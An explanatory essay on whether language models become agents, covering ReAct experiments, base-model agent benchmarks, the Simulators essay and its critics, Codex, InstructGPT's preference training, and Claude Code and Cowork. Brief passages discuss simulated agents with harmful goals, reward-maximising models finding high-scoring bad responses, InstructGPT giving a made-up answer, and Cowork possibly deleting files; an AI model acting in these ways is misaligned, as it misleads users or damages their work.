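ALFWorld has six types of task, and the test used 134 games set aside for evaluation. For each type, Yao and colleagues annotated three example runs and made six prompts by using two runs at a time in different orders. They also tested the model on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where a run succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement in a customer's instruction. They compared the model with systems that other researchers had trained for each environment, mainly by imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded runs.

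| Method | Preparation | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Frozen PaLM-540B with one or two worked examples | 71% | 40.0% |
| Act | The same, without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | ALFWorld: 100,000 expert runs per task type; WebShop: 1,012 human runs | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | WebShop: a further 10,587 training instructions | – | 28.7% |
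| Human experts | – | – | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld figures are each method's best result over several trials. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and its worst prompt scored 48%, which was higher than the best trial of either other method.

Tools did not always help. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, PaLM-540B got 27.4% exactly right when it used ReAct with a simple search tool, and 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without searching. With ReAct, it often failed by repeating earlier thoughts and actions endlessly. The two smaller versions of PaLM did worse on these questions with ReAct than with any of the other three prompting methods. GPT-3 completed 78.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, but OpenAI had already trained that version to follow instructions, so it was not an unchanged text predictor.

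*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these successes. It attributes them to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and finds that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts accounts for them. Performance was also sensitive to trivial changes in the examples, such as synonyms. The lettuce and knife runs make the explanation from similarity plausible, because they are nearly the same apart from the nouns once the player has found the object. Yao's program also looks up each game's type to choose matching examples, so the model doesn't have to work out what kind of task it faces.

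This is good evidence against treating ReAct as proof of a general ability to plan, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a text predictor can act. Someone could have correctly expected PaLM only to continue patterns and still have been wrong to conclude that it would not get the knife washed.

### How base models do now

Developers now mostly build agents on post-trained models, and the usual tests are designed for these models. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered it infeasible to run base models through whole agent tasks, because base models struggle with complex instructions and tasks that take many turns. For *APTBench*, they instead collected records of successful runs by people and agents and turned them into nearly 6,000 questions about software work and web research. A typical question contains the task and the first few steps of a run. The model must pick the best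 plan for the next step from several options or write the next command.

Across the 14 base models tested, average scores on the software questions ranged from 22.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.6% for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. When the task was to fix a bug, no model wrote exactly the right next command more than about 30% of the time. This measure is strict, because a different command that works equally well counts as wrong. But the model always starts from a record of correct steps, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes, which is much of the difficulty of real agent tasks.

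Scores depended on both model size and training data. Among the Qwen3 models, the score rose from 24.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 38.8% at 4 billion, then levelled off at about 42%. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size and design. Qin and colleagues think this is mainly because of whether developers had chosen the pre-training data with agents in mind. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar effect from what it calls agentic pre-training, after which a base model with 2 billion parameters came close to Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. Some recent base models have therefore already trained on records of agents at work, not just ordinary text, so their scores are weaker evidence than PaLM's of what plain text prediction can produce.

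Base models that score higher on these questions also tend to do better, after post-training, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects. General tests are much worse predictors. Six models with nearly identical scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Some of what makes a model a good agent can therefore be measured before any post-training.

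A year later, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) ran base models through whole tasks in software and research. Ordinary agent programs often produced malformed runs because they rely on chat and tool-calling formats that base models have not been trained to use. The paper instead had the models continue text, much as Yao and colleagues had done in 2022. The resulting scores distinguished between base models, and even between versions saved at different points of the same pre-training run. Part of the earlier difficulty therefore came from using agent programs that did not suit base models.

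Base models still cannot dependably produce a whole successful run, so *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gives them the record of one, up to the first step that resolves the task, and tests them at that point. The resulting rankings of ten base models closely matched those of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

### The simulator view

*Simulators* (2022), an influential essay published a month before ReAct appeared, argues that a base model is not an agent, even if it can drive one. The pseudonymous researcher janus wrote it for Conjecture, an AI safety company. The essay calls a model trained on prediction a simulator, and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. The laws of physics determine how a person's body moves, but they don't share the person's goals, and they apply equally to rocks. In the same way, the model's probabilities determine how a text continues,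 and only some texts contain agents.

janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from this, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. It will continue a villain's speech as readily as a detective's, and it stops simulating both characters when the scene changes. In a traditional picture of AI, training shapes a system towards the goals it then pursues, but here the simulated agents are distinct from the trained network and can have goals that differ from its training objective.

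The essay also argues that pre-training gives the model no incentive to make future text easier to predict or to resist being switched off, because nobody feeds the model's output back to it or scores the consequences. An agent that wanted to predict well would have reason to do both. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus' Simulators*, gives the example of a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript and might phone the librarian at Oxford to ask what is in it. A language model doesn't consider this, even if it could explain how to make the call. PaLM's Wikipedia searches are consistent with his point. The model wrote search commands because its worked examples contained them, and nothing suggests that it was trying to improve its own predictions.

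This resembles the argument from design intent, since it starts from what training optimizes and concludes that the model is not an agent. But janus doesn't draw the usual further conclusion that the model's output won't behave like an agent. janus fully expects that it will, and the essay describes models of this kind as the only way, at the time, to get AI agents that behaved capably outside toy settings.

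### Replies to the simulator view

Once a program executes the text, the difference between a simulated agent and a real one may stop mattering. The knife ends up on the countertop whether the model wanted it there or was only continuing a story about someone who did. The essay quotes a version of this objection from a writer called Veedrac, who pointed out that even if a model doesn't care about the consequences of its actions, they can be the same as those of an agent that kills you. Alexander likewise allows that a simulator of an agent could be dangerous, because the simulated agent may have bad goals. The simulator view may still be right as a description of the network, but it offers little reassurance about what the network will do when connected to tools.

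Another reply, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, disputes the premise that a model's output has no effect on its training. It draws on active inference, a theory of the brain in which an organism reduces its prediction errors both by learning and by changing the world. Text from language models ends up on the web, where later models train on it. If a model produces a good explanation of a formula and people copy it into papers and blogs, the next round of training reinforces whatever computation produced it. Over time, training could favour computations that pull the world towards the model's predictions, even though the model wants nothing. The essay calls the later steps of this argument speculative. If it is right, the way people use a model can change what pre-training rewards while the loss formula stays the same.

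The objective also may not settle what the trained network is. janus makes the claim on the condition that the network has learned to do what the objective measures, which is an empirical question. The comparison with physics may mislead here. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever compiled the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. A network under that kind of pressure could develop planning or search of its own, and researchers would have to study the network to find out. A comment on the essay *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* lists several critics of the simulator view, including Turner, who thinks that talk of models "simulating" things often gives a false sense of understanding.

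The argument from the training process is also limited to networks trained on prediction alone. Reinforcement learning on tasks samples the model's output and scores the result, so the argument doesn't cover models post-trained this way.

### In the model, or in the model and its loop

Willison (2023), in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, describes a model that requests actions and a program that runs them. On this description the program acts, but performance also depends on the model, since the program contains nothing about where knives are kept and the same method did poorly with smaller versions of PaLM. Cummins's kind of analysis is more useful because it assigns a contribution to each part. The model chooses the next line, the worked examples supply the format and the outline of a plan, and the game turns commands into events. The program passes text between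 them and keeps the record.

That record affects what the model does next. When Yao and colleagues took a failed run, deleted a false sentence from one of the model's thoughts and added hints to another, the model went on to complete the task. In another experiment they restricted the thoughts to stating the current goal. One of these thoughts described the goal as finding "a clean knife", and the model put the knife on the countertop unwashed. The weights were identical in all these runs. Text outside the model, which anyone with access to the program could edit, partly guided the later steps.

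The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, suggested in 2020 that GPT-3 might be "an engine that can be used under the hood to drive many agents", and that perhaps we should assess those larger systems for agency, rather than GPT-3 itself. Under the working definition of an agent, which requires only actions through tools, PaLM-540B is an agent only when it runs in its loop, whatever Google's reasons for building it. A defender of the argument from design intent can reply that the argument was only ever about the model. That protects the conclusion, but we can then no longer use it to predict what happens when someone adds about twenty lines of code.

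ReAct changed very little in order to get this result:

| Part | Did it change? |
|---|---|
| Weights | No. They were the same before and after every run. |
| Training data | No. The worked examples were only in the prompt. |
| Program around the model | Yes. A loop executed the model's lines and returned the results as text. |
| Purpose | Only in the experiment, where researchers at Princeton and Google used PaLM to complete tasks. |

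## GPT-3, Codex and the chat assistant: an unplanned ability that was then trained for

Yao and colleagues used PaLM without changing its weights. OpenAI's researchers instead trained new models to strengthen abilities that they had not trained for but had noticed in GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter text predictor the company released in 2020. Over the next two years, they did this first for writing code and then for following instructions.

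### From simple programs to Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recall that early experiments with GPT-3 showed it could write simple programs from Python docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of functions. The ability was rudimentary, but it excited them because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. It probably came from code that happened to be in the training text. In Python files, the code usually follows the docstring, so writing a program from a description is a way of continuing a text.

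To make Codex, OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub and kept 159 gigabytes of them. It then trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The objective was still to predict the next token.

They also wrote a test, HumanEval, which runs the model's code rather than comparing it with a reference solution, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. It has 164 problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. The model receives the first line of a function and its docstring and has to write the rest. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the program on particular inputs and check the outputs. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

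An easy problem asks for a list with every number increased by one, and about 90% of the programs that the largest Codex model wrote for it were correct. When the task was to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, 17% were. Because the results vary so much from one attempt to the next, Chen and colleagues report the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

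Here $n$ is the number of programs they drew from the model for each problem (200), and $c$ is the number that passed. The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ programs that contain only failures, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the problems. If 34 of the 200 programs pass, the estimate is 17% for one attempt and about 85% for ten.

| Model | Code in its training | One attempt | 100 attempts |
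|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 12 billion parameters | Whatever was in general text | 0% | – |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 8% of a mixed collection | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 8% of a mixed collection | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | GitHub Python | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | GitHub Python | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | The same, then standalone functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

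Chen and colleagues attribute the 0% to GPT-3, but the model that scored it has 12 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how the full-sized GPT-3 would have done. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which other developers had trained on a broad mixture of text, are a useful comparison because both solved some problems without being dedicated coding models. The amount of code a model had been trained on would predict these scores better than what its makers called it.

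The last row of the table shows a further round of secondary adaptation. Files on GitHub also contain settings, scripts and stored data, which have little to do with writing a function from a description. Chen and colleagues therefore collected about 50,000 problems with working solutions, from programming contests and from projects that test their own code. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, since these were probably ambiguous or too hard. They then trained Codex on the solutions to the remaining problems to produce Codex-S.

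### How much of GPT-3 was left in Codex

GPT-3's unplanned ability to write code gave OpenAI the idea for Codex, but most of what Codex could do seems to have come from the new data. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a trained GPT model made training faster but gave no better results than starting from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. This differs from Gould and Vrba's scenario, in which flight needed the feathers that were already there.

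Codex inherited GPT-3's way of dividing text into tokens, which suited English better than code. Python uses runs of spaces to mark structure, and the old scheme used many tokens for them. Chen and colleagues added special tokens for runs of different lengths, so code took about 30% fewer tokens to represent. This is a small but unusually clear secondary adaptation, since one can identify both the inherited scheme and the change made to it.

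The prediction objective also affected Codex's behavior. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. This gap grew with model size. The behavior makes sense for a system trained to continue files as the original programmers would have, because buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. Codex also had difficulty describing existing code, since descriptions usually come before the code. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for that task, and it produced some descriptions such as "I just found this function online".

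These results support the softer form of the argument from design intent, which treats design as evidence. Someone who knew only that Codex was for helping programmers would not have expected it to add bugs to a buggy file, but someone who knew the training objective might have. Even that person could not have inferred from the objective alone that Codex could solve more than a quarter of the problems at the first attempt.

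A strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course could still have solved more of them. By late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### InstructGPT and the use of human preferences

Like other base models, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is different from the aim to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". To address this, they made InstructGPT from GPT-3 by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the fine-tuning. Contractors also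 ranked four to nine model responses for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on these rankings to predict their preferences.

A ranking of $K$ responses breaks down into $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs. For each pair, the reward model outputs a score $r(x, y)$ for the prompt $x$ with the preferred response $y_w$ and another with the less preferred response $y_l$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

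averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is about 1.31. The reward model thus learns a numerical scale from people who only ever said which response was better.

The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\text{new}}(z)\right]$$

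where $P_{\text{new}}$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{demo}}$ is the model trained only on the demonstrations, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that the researchers choose. The first term rewards responses that people would probably like. The second penalises the model for moving too far from the demonstrations, because a model that pursues the score without limit can find responses that score well and are bad.

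In the last term, $z$ is text from GPT-3's original training data, so this is the pre-training objective again. Ouyang and colleagues included it because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding the term reversed most of that decline. They were therefore still training InstructGPT to predict ordinary text in the final stage, whereas nobody kept refining Play-Doh for cleaning wallpaper. If re-optimization gives a model a new function, the new function did not replace the old one here.

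### What the preference training achieved

The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the first group, who had supplied some, were not simply rewarding their own taste. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

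All this took little computation compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. For the largest model, training on demonstrations used 4.9 and reinforcement learning used 60, together less than 2% of the pre-training total.

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 partly because it more readily used abilities that GPT-3 already had. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began one. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 answered about half the time, but in one instance it wrote a set of multiple-choice answers instead. InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably. Code and languages other than English made up only a tiny part of the new training data, so training on one set of requests had changed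 how the model treated requests in general.

Users partly determined which requests the models were trained on. People seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first ones, basing some on uses people had described when applying for access. OpenAI then trained later versions mostly on prompts that customers had typed into an early InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this implicitly fits the model to what customers find valuable. Only 8.4% of the customer prompts were chat, while 45.6% asked for generated text such as stories.

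ChatGPT, the chat assistant OpenAI released at the end of 2022, came out of the same approach, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024).

### What OpenAI said its models were for

OpenAI's published descriptions of its models changed along with the models. In 2019, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with a model card, a short document about a model's uses and limits. According to excerpts on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, the main intended users were AI researchers, who would study what such models can do and where they go wrong. OpenAI also listed likely secondary uses, including code autocompletion and chat bots. It advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people without first studying its biases for that use, and it did not support uses that required the generated text to be true.

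The description of GPT-3 was much more open-ended. Ouyang and colleagues say that the GPT-3 models can be adapted to a wide range of tasks and that their behaviour is poorly understood, and customers proposed their own uses when they joined the waiting list. Codex had a more specific purpose. Chen and colleagues expected it to help programmers find their way around unfamiliar projects, turn descriptions by people who cannot code into draft programs, and support teaching. A separate version already powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. InstructGPT's makers wanted it to follow instructions and be truthful, although OpenAI had told users of GPT-2 not to count on that model for truthful output.

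Within three years, two uses that OpenAI had listed as secondary became the purposes of new models. The GPT-2 card mentions coding, so that use was at least partly foreseen, but it was unplanned in the sense that nobody had trained GPT-3 for it. The card gives research as the main use, so these documents don't suggest that OpenAI's purpose was prediction.

### Can later training direct a model at the world?

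The theories of function discussed so far concern what a whole product is for. Some philosophers apply similar theories to a system's internal states, to explain how a state can be about something. For example, when a frog shoots out its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say that it mistook the dirt for a fly because natural selection gave its visual system the function of detecting flies. Without such a function, the frog's response would not be a mistake.

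Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this idea to language models. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things outside language, or whether only its human readers connect them with the world. On their account a state must meet two conditions:

- it carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes;
- selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information.

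They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned of it from others. A language model learns from human writing, and people's dealings with the world have shaped that writing.

The kind of training matters for the second condition. Pre-training rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of an artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model could learn to predict it very well, so success at prediction does not seem to require any function directed at the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore relies on later training. If people reward a model for factually accurate answers, its success depends on what the world is like, and the training preserves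 internal states because they carry information about the world.

They allow, more tentatively, that prediction may sometimes be enough. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers could also edit that activity to test whether the model used it to choose moves. Keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move, so training would tend to favour it. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language model training in general satisfies the selection requirement.

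Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model's states are about something. He argues that fine-tuning is not why language models are impressive, since GPT-3 was impressive without it. The figures for InstructGPT partly support him, because its extra training took little compute and GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks with careful prompting. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether output has meaning does not depend on how impressive it is, since many simple animals have states that are about something. Their reply seems right if functions come from selection, because a brief period of selection can create a new function without adding much ability. Grindrod himself proposes that a model's words get their meaning from the human language they belong to, whatever functions its internal states have.

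*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious difficulty, arguing that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs, not the world. InstructGPT is a good example, because its reward was based on the preferences of contractors, who put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a better case with code, at least where developers reward a model for passing unit tests, because whether a program passes does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

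They also discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into steps but is never trained on the results, and conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By the same reasoning, a loop that executes PaLM's commands gives PaLM no new function, even if the commands succeed in getting the knife washed. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the states that carry meaning in systems with tools and memory belong to the model or to the whole system.

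If they are right, later training can give a model functions that pre-training did not, as Grzankowski and colleagues also hold. But such functions do not make the model an agent. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states about the world are probably not enough for agency or understanding.

Codex and InstructGPT changed different things:

| Part | GPT to Codex | GPT-3 to InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
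| Weights | Changed | Changed |
| Training data | Python code from GitHub | Demonstrations, rankings and customers' prompts, with some of the original text |
| Training objective | Unchanged: next-token prediction | Changed in the last stage, with prediction kept as one term |
| Program around the model | No agent loop. Tests ran the code, but the results did not go back to the model. | No agent loop. Training scored one response at a time. |
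| Stated purpose | From many possible uses to writing code | From many possible uses to following instructions |

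## Claude Code and Cowork: from chat assistant to coding agent to office agent

OpenAI trained new models to make Codex and InstructGPT, whereas Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began with a small program that one engineer wrote around a model the company already sold. People soon used Claude Code for much more than programming, and in January 2026 Anthropic gave it a friendlier interface and launched it as Cowork, an agent for office work. For both Claude Code and Cowork, changes to the program are fairly easy to trace, but changes to the model are much harder to establish.

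### A chat program with a shell tool

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and started building prototypes to learn the company's API, which other programs use to send requests to Claude. He describes the first one in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, the transcript of an early 2026 interview. It was a chat program that ran in a terminal, a window for typing commands, so that he wouldn't have to build a graphical interface.

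To try out tool use, Cherny gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 a single tool, which let it run commands in the computer's shell. He had copied the tool from an example in Anthropic's documentation and had little idea what the model could do with it. He asked it to read a file, and it used the standard command for that. Then he asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a script in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, to look up the song in his music player. Cherny had not asked for a script and had not thought the model could do this. The episode shows only that the model used a tool well when a question required one, though Cherny concluded that it "just wants to use tools".

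Two other accounts give a different order of events. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview with Cherny and the product manager Cat Wu, Cherny says he first had the program react to his music and explain what was on his video player, and only later gave it access to the terminal and the ability to code. According to *How Claude Code is built* (2025), the prototype could use AppleScript before Cherny widened its access to the terminal, an idea he had after talking to Wu about how agents use computers. If he had already set the model up to write AppleScript, its answer about the music was less surprising. In every version, though, the model used its ability to write code for a task unrelated to software.

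Anthropic had been working towards agents for some time. Cherny says that the company had long bet on coding, and planned to teach its models to code, then to use tools, and then to use computers. The documentation he copied from already showed customers how to connect Claude to a shell. So although most people used Claude as a chat product, "built to chat" was a poor description of what Anthropic wanted from the model.

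Cherny also told Latent Space that "there was no master plan" for Claude Code. This is compatible with the company's long-term bet, since Anthropic could have planned its models but not this product. His account in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, is tidier. There he says the company meant to develop strong coding abilities first, test products on technical customers and then offer them to everyone else. He gave that interview after Cowork's launch, when the steps were easier to see as a strategy.

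### From prototype to coding agent

Two days after building the first prototype, Cherny gave it to his team, and the next day he found a colleague using it to write code. It wasn't very good at writing code. Engineers mostly used it to run routine commands, such as those for version control, and to write tests, where mistakes did less harm. The tool still spread so quickly inside Anthropic that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, it was writing perhaps 10% of Cherny's own code.

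Willison (2025) quotes Cherny as saying that Claude had earlier struggled to punctuate shell commands correctly and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. In thirty days at the end of that year, Claude Code and a newer model, Opus 4.5, wrote every line of the 259 sets of changes he added to the company's code.

Both the program and the model had changed by then. Cherny told Latent Space that Anthropic can build a new behaviour into the model or into the program around it, or leave users to combine Claude Code with other tools. For example, when a conversation gets too long for the model, the program has Claude summarize it and continues from the summary. The team rewrites the program constantly, and Cherny says no part of it is more than about six months old. He still attributes most of the progress to the models. By his rough estimate, additions to the program improve performance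 by 10 or 20%, until the next model makes them unnecessary.

Anthropic wanted its models to get better at this kind of work. Wu said the company was aiming for models that could complete more complex tasks with as much autonomy as possible, including finding information and combining tools. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) adds that Cherny's team was supposed to look for products that could generate signals for improving the models. This suggests that Anthropic hoped to learn from use, but it does not establish that the company trained any model on Claude Code sessions. The public record does not show how much of the improvement came from training for this product and how much from training for coding in general.

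### Uses outside programming

Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), that it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, but "then quickly began using it for almost everything else". One person used it to monitor tomato plants, another to recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive, and others to book theatre tickets or file their taxes. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes people who had never opened a terminal before and were now using Claude Code to organize folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas.

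Most of these stories come from Anthropic, which sells the product and did not say what share of Claude Code's use was outside programming. But they show that people were willing to install an unfamiliar kind of program to get this help.

In *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison called Claude Code "poorly named" because it can automate anything that a person can do by typing commands into a computer. He thought it was "best described as a general agent". His subject was Skills, folders of instructions and scripts that Claude loads when a task needs them. Willison (2025) quotes Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who said that Skills grew out of a prototype he had built to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent. Zhang said his team had realized that the agent needed only a shell and a file system.

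If Willison is right, the tomato grower did not give Claude Code a new ability. The kea is a similar case, since it may cut into sheep with the beak it already had. But Willison was describing what the program could do, which he later said was almost anything "provided you know what you're doing with it". Most office workers do not know how to use a terminal, so Claude Code was still a product for programmers in practice, even though it had the abilities of a general agent.

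### How Cowork differs from Claude Code

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, at first only for subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month. It wrote that the many uses of Claude Code other than programming had "prompted" it to build Cowork. Cherny says that building it took about ten days and that Claude Code wrote all the code. Every's *Vibe Check Claude Cowork Is Claude Code for the Rest of Us* reports that Anthropic sped up its timeline when it saw people using Claude Code outside programming. Anthropic therefore seems to have already had something similar in mind, and users led it to release the product sooner.

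A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder and describes a task, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan and then reads, edits or creates files until the task is done. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, tried it on a folder of drafts for his blog. He asked which recent drafts he had not yet published and which of those were closest to being ready:

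1. Claude ran a shell command that listed the text files changed in the past 90 days, and found 46 drafts.
2. It ran 44 web searches of his site to check which of them he had already published.
3. It recommended three drafts. The third was a set of upgrade instructions that he had already published elsewhere and had never intended for the blog.

Claude did this much as a programmer would, though Willison did not have to write any code or commands. The office agent relied on an ability that Anthropic had developed for coding.

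Willison concluded that Cowork was ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a safer place to run. It appeared as a new tab in Claude's desktop app, alongside chat and code. He had Claude Code examine the app, and it found that Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps Claude away from files the user has not shared. Anthropic also added skills for making documents and presentations. Nolan reports that it added protection against deletions after a user accidentally removed some files. Programmers usually keep old versions of their files and can undo such a mistake, but office workers often cannot, so the protection is a secondary adaptation to a new group of users.

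Cowork kept Claude Code's agent loop. Anthropic wrote that Cowork had "the very same foundations" as Claude Code, and Cherny calls it "the same agent". In *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026), Nolan suggested that inheriting proven abilities could give Cowork an edge over assistants built from scratch. But Every found Cowork less robust than Claude Code on launch day, so it did not inherit all of those abilities in full.

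Willison's screenshots show Cowork running on Opus 4.5, the model Cherny had been using with Claude Code in December, so Anthropic launched the office agent without making a new model for it. It is not publicly known whether the company had trained Opus 4.5 on office tasks, or whether it has since trained other models on Cowork sessions. We therefore cannot tell whether the model alone meets a strict version of the re-optimization criterion. As with Play-Doh, most of the development that outsiders can see went into what surrounds the material, which in this case is the model.

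The launch post also says that in Cowork Claude works "with much more agency than you'd see in a regular conversation". Since Anthropic did not make a new model for Cowork, this difference must come largely from the program and the tasks people give it. Anyone who expected Claude always to wait for the next message, as it does in a chat window, would have been wrong about Cowork. Anthropic warned users that Claude might misread an instruction and delete files, a risk that hardly arises in chat. Safety training made for conversations does not always carry over to agents.

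### A product released to discover its uses

Anthropic wrote that it was releasing Cowork early because "we want to learn what people use it for", and it encouraged users to try things they did not expect to work. Cherny had given Latent Space a similar reason for Claude Code, saying that the team wanted to learn how people use agents and had started with coding because people already used agents for it.

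He calls the principle behind this "latent demand", which means looking for things people already go to some trouble to do and making them easier. Some early users of Claude Code wrote notes for themselves and had the model read them, so the team made the program load a file of standing instructions automatically. Others kept asking Claude to plan a change without writing any code yet. Cherny noticed this one Sunday night and spent half an hour building a "plan mode", which only adds one sentence to the prompt, a request not to code. Cowork came about the same way, on a larger scale.

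Cowork's makers intended its function to drift but did not know where that would lead, whereas function drift usually suggests that users move in a direction the makers did not intend. They supplied a few use plans, such as sorting a downloads folder, and left users to work out the rest. Cowork's purpose at launch therefore gave little basis for inferring its behaviour, because part of that purpose was to find out what the product was good for.

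Six months later, Anthropic published some results. An automated system sorted 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026, from more than 600,000 organizations, into 20 types of work:

| Type of work | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and servers | 7.0% |
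| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales operations | 4.0% |
| All others | 14.2% |

Anthropic describes about half of this as "the work around the work", tasks such as status reports, slide decks and onboarding checklists that many jobs involve but few people consider their main responsibility. It contrasts this with Claude Code, which developers mostly use for the central part of their job. Software development and running software together still make up almost 16% of the Cowork sessions.

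The largest category is so large partly because Anthropic's list has no separate entries for finance, marketing or human resources. The figures cover only three weeks, which is too short a period to show whether use is still drifting. The shares shifted around 11 May, but Anthropic thinks this came from a change in its labelling rather than in users' behaviour.

### How much paid work these agents can do

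The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields including data analysis, graphic design, architecture and video. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that human judges compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Half of the projects took the professionals more than 11.5 hours, so the projects are probably much harder than a typical Cowork session.

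When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Opus 4.6 running in Cowork later reached 4.17%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Anthropic has since replaced that model. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

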